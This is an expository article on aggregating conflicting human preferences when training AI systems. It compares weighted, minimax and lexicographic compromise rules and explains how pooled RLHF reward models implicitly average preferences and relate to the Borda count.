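# Aggregating Conflicting Human Preference Constraints: Worst-Case and Weighted Compromise

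## What preference constraints are and how they come to conflict

A preference constraint is a demand that a person or group places on how an AI system behaves, such as a limit on how blunt its replies can be, a warning with any medical advice, or no refusals of harmless requests. One system usually serves many people, and when their demands cannot all be met at once, whoever trains the system has to choose a compromise. A weighted compromise minimises the average shortfall across groups, usually giving larger groups more weight. A worst-case (minimax) compromise minimises the largest shortfall for any one group.

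### Constraint sets

A person's or group's constraint set is the set of behaviours they find acceptable. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, define this set by a threshold. Each stakeholder assigns a utility to every option on a menu and accepts a proposal if its expected utility reaches that stakeholder's minimum. A proposal that everybody accepts must lie in all the sets, and there may be no such proposal. In their smallest example, a system picks between two options at random. One stakeholder wants the first option at least 60% of the time and the other wants the second at least 60% of the time, which is impossible because the shares would add up to at least 120%. Choo and colleagues advise changing the menu in that situation, since more searching will not help. That advice is sound when somebody can follow it, but often nobody can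 change the menu soon, or at all, and the system still has to act.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2025) imagines a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt assistant would tell the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warm one would acknowledge that this sounds stressful, then suggest one quick run-through. Suppose an assistant's bluntness is a number from 0 to 30, and the trainer must set it once for all users. Group A, 80% of users, accepts anything from 0 to 3. Group B, the other 20%, accepts 8 to 10.

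No setting satisfies both groups, and any setting strictly between 3 and 8 satisfies neither. A group's violation is the distance from the setting to the nearest point in that group's constraint set. At 6, group A's violation is 3 and group B's is 2. At 2, group A's is zero and group B's is 6. Treating one point of bluntness as equally bad for both groups is a large assumption.

Both groups' sets are convex, meaning that each contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A filled circle is convex, but a crescent is not, because the line joining its tips passes outside it. Convexity matters for compromise because it makes "move towards what this group accepts" a definite instruction. Every point outside a filled circle has exactly one nearest point in it, whereas from the centre of a crescent's hollow, every point along the inner edge is equally near, so the instruction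 would be ambiguous.

Convexity also limits how many acceptable sets are needed to show a conflict. By Helly's theorem, if finitely many convex sets on a line have no point in common, at least two of them don't overlap. So if a thousand groups each accepted one unbroken range of bluntness, and no setting pleased them all, some two of those groups would have no acceptable setting in common. With more dimensions, every pair of sets can overlap even when no point lies in all of them, as with the three sides of a triangle. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) applies the theorem to mixtures of m choices, where a conflict always shows up among at most m of the acceptable sets.

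### How preferences reach a model

Trainers mostly collect preferences as comparisons rather than as explicit constraints, which users rarely provide. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to update the model using those choices. It is now one part of a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

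Most RLHF rests on the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 depends on the gap between their scores:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. A reward model is a network that assigns such a score to any prompt and response. In practice it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over those choices.

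Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A reward model of this kind therefore has no natural zero, and nothing in it marks the point at which a response becomes acceptable. As Lambert notes, the winner of a comparison may be a poor response that was paired with a worse one. Deriving a constraint set from comparison data therefore requires a threshold from another source. Information about the strength of a preference also tends to be lost. In Anthropic's early work on Claude, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which response they preferred.

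The final stage changes the policy, which is the model's rule for producing responses, given as a probability for each response to each prompt. Reinforcement learning raises the following quantity:

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when the new policy often produces responses that the old one rarely produced. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Suppose the starting policy gives a warm reply half the time and a blunt reply half the time, and the warm one scores a point higher. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the warm reply. With β at 1, it gives the warm reply 73% of the time, and with β at 0.5, 88%.

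Trainers use this penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people like, and a policy optimized too hard against it produces high-scoring nonsense. Lambert reports that most implementations still used the penalty as of 2026.

### Reward vectors

A single score per response cannot record that one group likes the response and another does not, so the obvious fix is to keep several scores. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) describes each policy by a reward vector, which lists the policy's expected reward for each group or objective, with the KL penalty subtracted from each entry. The achievable set contains every reward vector that some available policy can earn. Each group also has a target set, which contains the vectors it would regard as good enough. The groups' demands conflict when no vector in the achievable set lies in every group's target set.

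Another example from Choo and colleagues puts numbers on this. Three stakeholders value three options as follows, and each has a minimum.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Each of the three options, used alone, leaves at least one person below their minimum reward. A policy that uses the options 25%, 60% and 15% of the time earns the reward vector (0.64, 0.725, 0.32), which meets all three minimums. If policies can mix options, the achievable reward vectors form a filled triangle, which is convex, with the three options at its corners. If a policy must always use the same option, only the corners are achievable, and the three people's constraints conflict because no corner meets all three minimums. Whether constraints conflict therefore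 depends on which policies are available as well as on what people want.

The missing zero point matters again here because a target set needs a threshold. Xiong and Singh fix where each scale starts by assuming a known baseline policy that earns the same known reward on every objective. They leave the threshold to human judgment or tuning. This is a reasonable starting point for the mathematics, but the comparisons supply neither the baseline reward nor the threshold.

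### Disagreement and noise

The entries of a reward vector can stand for groups or for objectives. The algebra is the same either way, but the two cases differ in who bears the loss when one entry is traded for another. One user may want replies that are both helpful and harmless, and Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that a very helpful reply may necessarily carry some risk of harm. That user can give up a little of one for more of the other, and both the loss and the gain are theirs. When the entries stand for groups, making the assistant blunter to suit group B leaves group A worse off.

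Conflict between people and conflict between objectives can also overlap. In the multi-group model of Xiong and Singh, the groups agree on how well a response does on each objective but differ over how much each one matters. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes two related problems. A system may have the wrong objective, or the people it serves and affects may want different things. Correcting the objective may not settle the disagreement, since a system can work transparently and almost perfectly for one group at the expense of the rest.

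Some disagreement in the data does not reflect conflicting preferences, because annotators make mistakes, get tired, and answer questions on which they have no view. Suppose that annotators choose a warm reply over a blunt one in 80 of 100 comparisons. A fifth of the annotators may belong to group B and prefer the blunt reply, or everyone may belong to group A and a fifth of the labels may be mistakes. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the warm reply the same lead in both cases, about 1.39 points. A trainer can tell the cases apart only by recording who gave each label and asking the same people again. Members of group B would pick the blunt reply again, while most annotators who had picked it by mistake would switch to the warm one.

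Looking only at totals can hide large errors about individual groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct a case with two groups of equal size, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The overall share is 50% in both the data and the prediction, even though the model is wrong about each group.

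In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude that most disagreement between annotators reflects taste or prompts with more than one sensible reading, rather than noise. They studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers then sorted samples of these cases by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. Differences of taste about length figured in 38% and 44% of the sampled cases, and errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%. The sorting required judgment, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same new samples, so the broad conclusion looks more reliable than the exact percentages.

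By contrast, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research in which people readily answered questions about which they had no opinion, then gave a different answer when asked again. In an experiment on human-feedback data, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Because these errors lean in one direction rather than scattering evenly around the truth, collecting more labels of the same kind would not cancel them out.

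Both findings can hold. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many choices between two concrete responses rest on stable preferences, and they worry most about abstract or value-laden judgments. They also describe a case that repeated questions cannot detect, in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each answers consistently, and in the data they look just like members of groups A and B, but clearer instructions might resolve the disagreement.

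Noise and conflict need to be distinguished because they call for different remedies. If there is one right answer and the labels scatter around it, the task is estimation, and better statistics or more labels help to find that answer. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) classify the usual fitting of reward models as this kind of estimation. They object that it suits cases where labels are noisy observations of a shared truth, whereas people with different values can disagree without anyone being mistaken. For such disagreements, they propose choosing a rule by the properties it should have, such as ranking one response above another when everyone prefers it.

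*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three voting rules elect three different options from the same ballots. Twenty-three voters rank three options. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, gives the options 25, 24 and 20 points and elects the one with 25. Instant runoff eliminates that option first, because only six voters rank it first, and elects the one with 20. Ranked pairs, which compares the options in head-to-head majority votes, elects the one with 24. No ballot is mistaken, and ten times as many ballots in the same proportions would produce the same three results.

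Groups A and B are in the same position. There is no correct level of bluntness to estimate for them, so somebody has to pick a rule. To choose between a weighted and a worst-case compromise, it helps to know how each rule handles demands like these, whom it protects, and what happens to it when the sets are not convex.

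## The weighted average, the minimax point and the rules between them

The weighted compromise and the worst-case compromise are the two ends of one family of rules. Write dᵢ(x) for group i's violation at setting x, and wᵢ for the group's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For any number q from 1 upwards, the rule is to choose the x that minimises

(w₁d₁(x)^q + w₂d₂(x)^q + …)^(1/q)

When q = 1, this expression is the weighted average violation. A higher q gives large violations disproportionately more influence. At q = 2, for example, a violation of 4 adds sixteen times as much to the sum as a violation of 1 with the same weight. As q grows without limit, the largest violation dominates the sum, and the whole expression approaches the size of that violation.

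### Solving the bluntness example

Group A, with 80% of users, accepts a bluntness of 0 to 3, and group B, with 20%, accepts 8 to 10. Only settings from 3 to 8 are worth considering. Below 3, raising bluntness to 3 helps B and stays within A's range, and above 8, lowering it to 8 helps A and stays within B's range. At a setting x between 3 and 8, A's violation is x − 3 and B's is 8 − x.

At q = 1, the rule minimises 0.8(x − 3) + 0.2(8 − x), which simplifies to 0.6x − 0.8. This rises with x, so the best setting is 3, where A has no violation and B has a violation of 5. The best setting stays at 3 while A is the larger group and jumps to 8 once B is. *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution* (Yu and Leitmann, 1974) accordingly treats simple majority rule as a q = 1 compromise.

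At q = 2 the quantity is 0.8(x − 3)² + 0.2(8 − x)², leaving out the square root, which doesn't affect the choice. Its slope is zero where 0.8(x − 3) = 0.2(8 − x), so x = 4. The same calculation for any q above 1 gives

(x − 3) / (8 − x) = (0.2 / 0.8)^(1/(q − 1))

The right-hand side is 1/4 at q = 2 and 1/2 at q = 3, and it approaches 1 as q grows. The two violations therefore approach each other, and the setting approaches 5.5.

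| q | Setting | A's violation | B's violation | Weighted average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.31 | 2.31 | 2.69 | 2.4 |
| infinity | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Group size does not affect the last row. The formula in effect multiplies each violation by wᵢ^(1/q), which approaches 1 as q grows for any positive weight. The minimax setting would still be 5.5 even if group B were 1% of users.

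A trainer who wants group size to affect the compromise can put the weights inside the maximum and minimise the larger of 0.8(x − 3) and 0.2(8 − x). *Compromise Solutions in Multicriteria Combinatorial Optimization* (Büsing, Goetzmann and Matuschke, 2011) places the weights this way, so they still matter as q goes to infinity. The two terms are equal at x = 4, which is also the q = 2 answer. This rule and the q = 2 rule always agree for two groups on a line, because both make the violations inversely proportional to the weights, but they usually differ when there are more groups. Anyone proposing a minimax compromise therefore has to specify whether group size counts, since it changes the answer by 1.5 points in this example.

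### Weights picked by an adversary

The largest weighted average of several numbers is the largest number, because all the weight can go on that number. Minimising the largest violation is therefore equivalent to a game in which the trainer picks a setting and an adversary who has seen it picks the weights that maximise the weighted average violation.

By the minimax theorem, the adversary loses nothing by going first if the available settings form a closed, bounded convex set and the violations are convex functions. A function is convex if its value partway between two points is never above the straight line joining its values at those points. Distance to a convex set is a convex function. Given two settings and the acceptable point nearest to each, the midpoint of the acceptable points is also acceptable because the set is convex, and its distance from the midpoint of the settings is at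 most the average of the two original distances.

Suppose the adversary goes first and puts weight λ on group A and 1 − λ on group B. If λ is above 1/2, the trainer picks 3 and the average violation is 5(1 − λ). If λ is below 1/2, the trainer picks 8 and the average is 5λ. The adversary does best with λ = 1/2, which gives 2.5, the same as the minimax value. So the worst-case rule is also a weighted average here, but with weights of 50% and 50% instead of 80% and 20%, which makes each member of group B count four times as much as a member of group A.

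These weights alone do not determine which setting the trainer should choose. With equal weights, the average violation is 2.5 at every setting from 3 to 8, so a trainer who minimised it could pick 3 and leave group B with a violation of 5. Singling out 5.5 requires a second condition, that the adversary has no reason to change the weights. At 3, moving all the weight to B would double the average. The violations must be equal for the adversary to gain nothing by moving weight.

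The tie occurs because the trade-off is a straight line, with group B gaining exactly what group A loses. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019), which concerns medical classifiers, states that when the set of possible group errors is convex, some weights have the fair point as their unique solution. A unique solution requires the trade-off curve to bend at the fair point, and here it doesn't. Adjusting the weights is still a useful way to search for the minimax point. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) repeatedly revises the group weights to look for the classifier with the smallest worst-group error, and in its experiments the errors converged to the minimax value.

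### Ties and wasted improvements

Ties at q = 1 are common. *Introducing Multiobjective Complex Systems* (Dietz, Klamroth and colleagues, 2018) studies systems whose parts have separate decision makers, and defines a compromise as the point with the smallest sum, or the smallest maximum, of distances to several sets. To make the sum easier to compute, it replaces each set with a few sample points and measures distance one coordinate at a time. The best value in each coordinate is then a median, and with an even number of points, any value between the middle two is equally good.

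For q strictly between 1 and infinity, convexity rules out ties for the best score between settings that give the groups different violations. If two such settings tied, the setting halfway between them would score better than both. Settings that give the same violations can still tie. If both groups accepted everything from 2 to 3, for example, every setting in that range would give zero violations and score equally well.

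The minimax rule can tie two options even when one is better for some group and worse for none. Suppose a third group, C, cares only about how many follow-up questions the assistant asks and accepts at most one, while A and B don't mind either way. With bluntness at 5.5, an assistant that asks three questions produces violations of 2.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 2 for C. Asking only one question reduces C's violation to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged. The largest violation is 2.5 in both cases, so the minimax rule ranks the two options equally and may select the one with three questions.

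The first of these outcomes is not Pareto optimal, because another makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Yu and Leitmann list Pareto optimality as a property of every finite q, because when every weight is positive, reducing one violation without increasing another lowers the sum. Pareto optimality is not guaranteed when q is infinite.

The usual fix is a lexicographic rule, which minimises the largest violation, then minimises the second largest among the settings that achieve this, and so on. Group C now gets its single question. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (2018) gives an example with utilities, where higher is better. The lexicographic rule picks (0.6, 0.6, 0.7), while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a well-known bargaining rule, picks (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), even though the third person could have 0.7 without lowering anyone else's utility.

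*Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) proves that a closed, bounded convex set has exactly one lexicographic best point. To illustrate the proof with violations, suppose two different outcomes tie for best. They must contain the same numbers in a different order, such as (2.5, 1) and (1, 2.5). Their midpoint, (1.75, 1.75), lowers the largest violation from 2.5 to 1.75, so neither was best. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies the same steps to predictors that serve several groups, and notes that the choice between ranking utilities and ranking each group's relative improvement remains open.

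Büsing and colleagues also study a simpler rule that minimises the largest violation plus a small multiple of the sum of all violations. In the example with group C, this gives 5.5 and one question, the same as the lexicographic rule. The two rules can differ in other cases. To reduce the largest violation by a hundredth of a point, the lexicographic rule will accept any increase in the smaller violations, up to the level of the largest. The simpler rule accepts the increase only if the reduction in the largest violation exceeds the small multiple of the rise in the sum.

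### The matching family for rewards

When groups have rewards to raise rather than violations to reduce, the corresponding family is the power means. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, write it for positive rewards u₁, u₂ and so on as

(w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + …)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the weighted power mean is the weighted average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the Nash product, which raises each reward to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. As p goes to minus infinity, it becomes the smallest reward, and the weights no longer matter. Pardeshi and colleagues cite a result showing that this is the only family that satisfies a short list of axioms. Two of these are that raising anyone's reward never lowers the aggregate score and that changing the common unit of measurement never changes a ranking.

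For rewards, the exponent runs downwards because the worst-off group has the smallest number instead of the largest. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) covers both rewards and harms, and calls a power mean of harms "malfare". The egalitarian rule has an exponent of minus infinity for welfare and plus infinity for malfare. Applying an exponent of plus infinity to rewards gives the largest reward. *Optimal Voting* (2026) describes that rule as largely representing unfairness, and includes it mainly because it is a special case of the power mean.

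The three stakeholders from Choo and colleagues, whose minimum rewards were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, show how far apart the rules can be. With equal weights and free mixing of the three options, the best policies are approximately these:

| Rule | Use of options 1, 2 and 3 | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Nash product (p = 0) | 0%, 60%, 40% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
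| Minimum (p = minus infinity) | 30%, 27%, 43% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

None of these policies meets all three thresholds. The average leaves stakeholder 3 short, the Nash product leaves stakeholder 1 short, and the minimum leaves both 1 and 2 short. A policy of 25%, 60% and 15% meets all three, and every rule in the violation family would select it or another policy with zero violations. The reward rules don't select it because their formulas don't include the thresholds. This is a strong reason to work with violations when people really do have a level that is good enough.

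Another problem with the Nash product is that it depends on where zero is set, and rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero. Pardeshi and colleagues compare rewards of (3, 0) with (1, 1). The average favours the first, while the minimum favours the second, as does the product, by 1 to 0. Adding one point to every reward makes the products tie at 4, and adding ten instead makes the first option win by 130 to 121. Adding the same constant to everyone's reward never changes which option the average or the minimum favours. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) nonetheless uses Nash welfare as its main example for training language models, because it increases when anyone gains and is still sensitive to those who have little. Anyone who trains a model this way first needs a defensible choice of zero.

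### From compromise programming to European values

The violation family goes back to operations research in 1973. Yu's *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* proposed measuring how far a decision falls from a "utopia point", made up of the best result each person could get if nobody else mattered. Yu called this distance group regret and let it vary with the exponent. Zeleny's chapter *Compromise Programming*, which has the same name as the method, appeared the same year. In the bluntness example, each group could have a violation of zero if it decided alone, so the utopia point is (0, 0) and each group's regret equals its violation.

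For two parties and a convex set of outcomes, Yu and Leitmann report that raising the exponent lowers both the total utility and the largest individual regret, so the exponent sets the trade-off between them. A sequel, *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, found that this pattern is almost impossible to obtain with more than two parties. The extremes of the family are still the weighted average and the minimax point, but raising the exponent between them need not improve the worst case at every step. Yu and Leitmann also warn that rescaling one person's utility has the same effect as changing that person's weight.

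*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) brought the method to AI. It aims to combine the different value systems of many people or countries into a single one for a machine to follow. Its distance formula has the form of the q-family, with each party's view as a point rather than a set. Minimising it is a standard statistical problem called ℓp-regression, and at q = 2 the solution is the weighted mean.

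As an illustration, they used data on 34 countries from the European Values Study, a large survey. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of its citizens who call religion important. They also scored, from −1 to 1, how religious and non-religious citizens judged adoption by homosexual couples and divorce. They then computed a European consensus twice, once weighting countries equally and once by population. The middle column below uses an exponent whose consensus is equally far from the consensuses at the two ends.

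| Consensus preference for religiosity | q = 1 | Transition point | q = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.504 | 0.543 | 0.580 |
| Population weights | 0.444 | 0.512 | 0.580 |

Weighting by population changes the result at q = 1, because large countries such as Germany, France and Britain lean towards permissiveness. It also turns the consensus on adoption from negative to positive, though only barely among religious citizens (0.007). At q = ∞ the weights make no difference. The value 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia, the most religious country at 0.94, and Czechia, the least religious at 0.22, and the other 32 countries could take any values between those two without changing it.

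The ties described above occur in these results too. With equal weights, the q = 1 consensus is a median of 34 numbers. The middle two belong to Lithuania (0.48) and Russia (0.51), so any value between them minimises the sum of absolute differences. Lera-Leri and colleagues report 0.504 and conclude that religiosity is slightly preferred, but choosing 0.49 would have reversed that conclusion.

The minimax rule also leaves some judgements undetermined. The widest disagreement is over adoption as judged by non-religious citizens, from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, so at least one country must be 0.775 or more from any consensus. On divorce, non-religious citizens range only from −0.45 in Armenia to 0.76 in Sweden, and any consensus from 0 to 0.32 keeps every country within 0.775. The published consensus is 0.234, whereas a lexicographic rule would have chosen the midpoint, 0.155.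 Lera-Leri and colleagues present the study as a simplified demonstration, and its results should not be taken as a measure of European opinion, but a real system built this way would need a stated rule for breaking ties.

Exponents between the ends are also hard to interpret. With population weights, Lera-Leri and colleagues found that an exponent of 2.5 gave judgements closer to the egalitarian end and value preferences slightly closer to the utilitarian one. They therefore recommend plotting the distances to both ends before choosing an exponent. A longer version, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), adds data from a Dutch consultation on energy policy. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues argue in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) that one consensus may represent hardly anyone when people differ widely. They instead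 form several agreements, each limited to what its members will concede, and report substantially higher individual utilities on the same two datasets.

Pardeshi and colleagues suggest inferring the exponent from a decision maker's past choices, and they tried this on a charity's food-allocation data. If the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected; if they are unknown, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. The inferred exponent reflects the decision maker's past behavior, which the people affected may not endorse. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a way to postpone choosing an exponent. They build a small portfolio of policies in which at least one is close to the best for each exponent in a wide range, and people then compare the policies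 directly.

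## How pooled training averages preferences without saying so

Pooled training fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, without regard to who gave them. It settles disagreements between groups, as a weighted or worst-case compromise does, but unlike those methods, it doesn't require the trainer to state the rule.

### What one reward model learns from mixed data

Suppose many annotators compare two responses, a and b, and a fraction p of them choose a. If the reward model gives that choice a probability P, its average loss on these comparisons is

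−p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

The slope of this expression is zero only at P = p, so the best fit reproduces the observed fraction. If group i supplies a share wᵢ of the comparisons and chooses a with probability pᵢ, that fraction is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes pooled training as implicit averaging over groups. Each group's weight is its share of the comparisons, which may differ from its share of the users.

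Pooled training averages choice probabilities, which can give a different answer from averaging rewards. Suppose group A, with 80% of annotators, chooses a over b with probability 0.62, while group B, with the other 20%, chooses b with probability 0.95. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the logarithm of a group's odds of choosing a equals that group's score for a minus its score for b.

| | Probability of choosing a | Lead of a, in points |
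|---|---|---|
| Group A (80%) | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Group B (20%) | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Weighted average | 0.506 | −0.20 |

The pooled model learns a probability of 0.506 for choosing *a*, which puts *a* ahead by 0.02 points. Averaging the rewards puts *b* ahead by 0.20. The results differ because a probability cannot go below zero, which limits how far group B's strong preference for *b* can lower the pooled probability. If group A had chosen *a* 63% of the time, *a* would have won however much group B disliked it, since 0.8 × 0.63 is already more than half.

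The effect of a 0.02 lead depends on the KL penalty. If the starting policy gives each response half the time, the trained policy gives response a 50.6% of the time with a penalty of β = 1, and 92% of the time with β = 0.01. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow this way when the policy is optimized hard.

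According to the summary in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025) traces the difference between pooling and averaging over individuals to a variance term that reflects how dispersed preferences are. A standard approximation shows how such a term works. The pooled probability is roughly the probability at the average lead, plus half the curvature of the Bradley-Terry curve there times the variance of the leads. The curve bends upwards below 50% and downwards above it, so this term pulls the result towards 50%. In the example, an average lead of −0.20 corresponds to a 45.1% chance of choosing a, and the variance term adds 2.3 points. The other 3.2 points arise because the disagreement is lopsided, with a small group feeling strongly and a large one mildly.

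More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the problem. If 506 of 1,000 anonymous annotators choose a, the 1,000 may be made up of groups A and B, whose average reward favours b, or they may all be nearly indifferent and lean slightly towards a. Halpern and colleagues show that this ambiguity arises whenever the curve relating strength of preference to the probability of a choice is not a straight line. Even group labels don't fully remove it, because a group that chooses a 62% of the time may share a mild preference or contain two camps with strong, opposing preferences.

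### What the smaller group loses

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower limit on the distance between the pooled reward model's parameters and those that would fit group i:

distance ≥ ε(1 − wᵢ) / 4D

D is an upper bound on the size of the features that describe a response, and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities, which is 0.57 in the example. If D is 1, the limit is about 0.03 for group A and 0.11 for group B. A group therefore does worse under this limit if its preferences are unusual or its share of the data is small.

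A second theorem extends the result to the policy, comparing the reward a group gets with what it would get from a policy trained for it alone. When groups want different things, any single policy falls short of at least one group's ideal, so calling this an impossibility result, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, makes pooling sound worse than it is. The more specific objection to pooling is that the guaranteed shortfall is larger for smaller groups.

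They tested the reward model on two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4, varying the ratio of the two groups in the training data. The first three columns below show their results. Their total gives both groups equal weight, so the last column shows it reweighted by each group's share of the data.

| Ratio | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Total | Total weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
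| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the minority's loss occurs between 1:1 and 2:1, where its accuracy drops below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who tracked only the share-weighted total would see almost no difference between the 1:1 and 10:1 models.

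The loss carried over to trained policies. In a small GPT-2 experiment, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% for concise ones, and pooled training produced positive but wordy reviews. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a larger model, Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to compare its answers before and after pooled training with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority data. Judged by the minority's preferences, the trained model won only 45% to 46% of comparisons for each of three pairs of groups. Each test used 50 prompts, so a single result of 45% could easily be chance, though the agreement across all three makes that less likely. The models are old and the annotators were simulated, but the averaging follows from the loss function, so it would affect newer models too.

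Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones, and collected 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. They then compared one pooled reward model with three separate ones, each fitted to a cluster of similar preferences.

| Group, as labelled in the study | Pooled model | Separate models |
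|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 (minority) | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 (majority) | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 (minority) | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

This is decent evidence that one simple model cannot fit three incompatible tastes, but weak evidence that majorities dominate. The three groups of raters were the same size, and Gopinadh and colleagues do not explain why they call one of them the majority. The pooled model also did worse than guessing overall, so part of the improvement may reflect a poor baseline. The researchers held out a quarter of the raters for testing, about 15 people, and did not train a policy on any of the reward models.

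### The link to the Borda count

With three or more responses, one set of scores usually cannot match every pair's choice probabilities. Halpern and colleagues show that when each response can have any score and data are unlimited, the best fit makes a response's average predicted chance of beating the others in the pool equal to the average share of annotators who preferred it to them. That average share is the response's Borda score, a rescaled Borda count. A higher share requires a higher reward, so the reward model ranks responses by Borda score. The underlying equation appeared in Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF in 2024.

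Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. Response a beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Response b beats a 40% of the time and always beats c, for an average of 70%. Response c averages 20%. The reward model therefore scores b highest, though it is the first choice of only the minority and the second choice of everyone else. Pooling thus does not always side with the majority. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and they cite the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

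The result also depends on which responses the annotators saw. Without c, which nobody ranks first, a would beat b by 60% to 40%. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and each copy adds weight to comparisons with that answer. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, correct for this by giving less weight to responses that are similar to many others. Their correction works, but it requires choosing a measure of similarity.

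Data cleaning can also change the aggregation rule. Many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority choice before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. In the example, a wins both of its contests and comes first. This cleaning step, which most people would regard as routine, would therefore determine whether the trained model favours a or b.

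### Overriding a unanimous preference

In this example, the Borda rule also violates pairwise majority consistency, an axiom proposed by Ge and colleagues. The axiom requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking is available. Majorities here favour a over b, b over c and a over c, but the Borda ranking puts b first.

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, since a response that everyone prefers to another always scores higher. Pooled training can lose this property in practice because a reward model computes scores from features that many responses share.

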